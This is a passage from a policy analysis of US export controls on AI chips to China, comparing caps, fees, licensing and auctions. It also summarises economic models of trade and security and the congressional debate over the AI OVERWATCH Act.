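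A fixed performance limit also becomes outdated. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that fixed limits don't protect America's relative advantage, which depends on the gap between the two countries' computing power. The Trump administration was reportedly planning to sell chips about 18 months behind the best ones, which would raise the limit as technology improved. Such a rule would keep the gap in quality steady, but without a cap it wouldn't limit how many chips are sold.

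### Licenses that come and go

H20 sales went from unlimited to none in April 2025, and then to an unknown number in July, although the chip itself had not changed. In August, President Trump defended the reversal by calling the chip "obsolete," according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

The H200 licenses then took months to arrive. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 applications a year. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* reports that the agency was already overstretched and had lost technical experts. A bill in Congress would let it appoint 25 new experts.

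Unreliable licenses can push buyers toward domestic chips even when imports are cheap. The company in the domestic chipmakers section would pay $7,000 more per chip to move to Huawei, including the cost of rewriting its software. If a sudden refusal would cost it $25,000 per chip in delays and idle buildings, it should switch once it thinks the chance of a refusal is above 28%. A cap with published rules would give the company less reason to switch, even if it let in no more chips than licensing did.

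*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that swings between strict and loose rules combine the disadvantages of both. China can legally stockpile equipment in the loose periods, while American companies can't rely on Chinese sales when they plan their research. The record on chipmaking machines and memory supports the stockpiling point better than the record on finished AI chips does.

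Licensing has one advantage over a fee: officials can refuse a dangerous buyer who would pay any price. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining licenses that depend on the buyer and the use with a ceiling on how many chips each buyer can get. The apparent limit of 75,000 chips for each pair of seller and buyer already works somewhat like this.

### Could Washington auction the licenses?

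No government appears to have auctioned export licenses for AI chips. The January 2026 rule would be a poor basis for an auction because it gives each product its own cap. Nvidia would be the only exporter bidding for the right to sell H200s, so it could offer almost nothing. If Chinese companies bid instead, Nvidia could raise its chip price until a license was worth little, as Krishna showed for import quotas on goods with a single foreign maker.

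A single cap on the total computing power exported by all sellers would bring AMD into the bidding. Nvidia might still buy most of the permits to keep AMD out of China. The government could set a minimum bid, but that would amount to a fee. An auction would probably also face the legal objections that Nvidia's lawyer raised to the 15% payment, since the government would again be charging for permission to export.

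Letting the winners resell their permits could also send chips to the most dangerous buyer, if that buyer bids the most. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quantities can be better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. For the US government, a chip in a university is not a perfect substitute for the same chip in a weapons laboratory. Officials could require approval for each resale, but that would bring back the delays of licensing.

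### What did the January 2026 policy test?

The H200 policy combines nearly all of these tools. The BIS rule includes a performance ceiling, the 50% cap and case-by-case licenses, and a separate tariff adds the 25% payment. CSIS's *Export Controls* asks whether conditions that protect supply for American customers turn a security tool into industrial policy, with the government directing what Nvidia makes and for whom.

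Other policies therefore explain some of what happened in 2026. In the monopoly example with a cost of $20,000, a 25% charge alone cuts sales from 600,000 chips to 467,000. If there were also a cap of 600,000, an observer might think it was holding sales down, although it would have no effect. In the real market, the performance ceiling shaped which chips companies ordered, licenses determined who could buy them, and Beijing's import limits kept deliveries low.

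Comparing AMD with Nvidia offers the best chance to isolate the cap's effect, because both companies face the same charge, licensing agency and Chinese restrictions. If AMD's deliveries stopped near its much lower cap while Nvidia's continued, the cap would be the likely reason.

### What the economic models say

Economic modeling of chip controls mostly compares taxes with bans, with little on caps. The most detailed recent model is in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025). In that model, export controls reduce what China learns, because countries learn from the goods they import. But the controls also discourage American research, because companies do more research when they can sell to a larger market.

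Ma and colleagues used patent citations from 1996 to 2019 to estimate that a 10% increase in trade raised the flow of knowledge by roughly 3% to 5%. They then simulated a higher cost of exporting American dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to China. In the simulation, Chinese companies in those industries did more research, but not enough to make up for what they no longer learned from imports. American research fell. Real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States.

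The best policy in the model depends on what Washington wants:

| Washington's aim | Best policy toward China | US real income | Chinese real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise American income | Subsidize exports in fields such as computing | +3.95% | +6.49% |
| Also lower Chinese income | Export taxes high enough to stop the trade | +1.43% | −1.05% |

Economics alone isn't enough to choose between these two rows. The model covers whole industries over the long run, while an AI company that buys an H200 mainly gains computing power rather than knowledge of how to make one. The income loss from controls in the model could therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a cap on chips. Treating controls as an extra cost also leaves out the rent that exporters or the treasury would collect under a cap.

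Evidence is mixed on whether export restrictions harm American research. Long assumes in the ITIF model that lost sales reduce chipmakers' research budgets, but a CSIS study of thirty companies, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no harm to innovation. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that lost Chinese sales may not reduce output while factories are at full capacity, but argue that companies plan research around the size of their future market. They would pair strict controls with tax credits for the affected industries. The credits would compensate exporters for a tighter limit, much as free permits once compensated Japanese carmakers.

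### Putting a price on security

Standard trade models include income but not security, so export controls nearly always look costly in them. The simplest remedy is to subtract an amount of harm for each chip exported, as in the Weitzman example, but that amount is hard to estimate.

*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) derives the best export tax for a government that faces a possible military conflict. The government cares about its people's consumption and about its military strength relative to a rival's. In the paper's chip example, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of American chip exports to China goes to the Chinese military, and 10 cents returns to the United States in electronics. A tax on those exports makes weapons more expensive for China, but it also makes electronics more expensive for Americans. The best tax is higher when the US government worries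 more about war, and lower when China can easily replace American chips with its own.

A ban is only a second-best policy in this model. It makes sense if the government must choose between no restriction and a complete one, and the ideal tax would be high. A cap of the right size could work as well as the tax if demand were predictable.

Alekseev and Lin estimate that the United States acts as if winning a conflict with China were worth 2.5 times its annual GDP. They infer this from US military spending, so they assume that Congress has chosen the right amount. The estimate is also sensitive to assumptions about existing weapons stocks. They also find that reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy, and that support for domestic defense production has about five times the effect of trade policy.

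Other trade models account for security in different ways. In *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024), trade policy can change the chance of a war. *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) considers how large countries use tariffs to win the loyalty of smaller ones. Concern about loyalty would also apply to caps like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered countries that were not rivals. None of these models includes a policy whose rules change every few months, so they probably underestimate the cost of discretionary licensing.

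### Should Congress review the sales?

The AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily ban exports of the best chips and add congressional review to the licensing of others. It would require an individual license for each covered export and end existing authorizations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* describes two performance thresholds. Chips above the lower threshold would need a license, and companies couldn't sell chips above the higher one to China and other countries of concern. The December 2025 draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

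The act is now close to passing. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval supporters needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defense bill. The ban would cover Blackwell-class chips and last at least 18 months. Two related bills would require companies to track exported chips and would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

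Supporters compare the review to the one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, also values the act's requirement that the Commerce Department certify exports won't leave American customers short of chips. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, would have preferred a ban on H200 sales but said the act would at least delay them. Bloomfield and Gordon's criticism of changing rules also supports writing a ban into law, because a president can't reverse a law within three months.

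Opponents make several objections. White House adviser David Sacks endorsed a post saying that the act would handicap the president in dealing with China. Republican congressman Darrell Issa said that "Congress is not a good regulator." He worried that reviews would delay production and suggested holding them at the start of the licensing process. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants chip measures kept out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry.

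The delay by itself would cost little. At the storage costs in the stockpiling section, holding a $30,000 chip for 30 days costs about $860, or $65 million for a license of 75,000 chips. Thirty days is also short compared with the months that BIS has taken, and Issa's suggestion would remove most of the delay.

Sacks's objection is harder to dismiss, because permission to sell chips can be useful in negotiations. But it is useful only if the president can grant and withdraw it, which makes supply unreliable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also expresses doubt that export controls alone can do much to slow Chinese AI.

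The arms-sale process suggests that Congress would rarely block a license. In 2019 it passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The ban on Blackwell chips would therefore matter more than congressional review. Because the ban might end after 18 months, some Chinese companies could put off buying older chips, and Huawei would have to plan for Nvidia's return. But Congress could extend the ban, and buyers who remember the H20 are unlikely to count on it ending on schedule.
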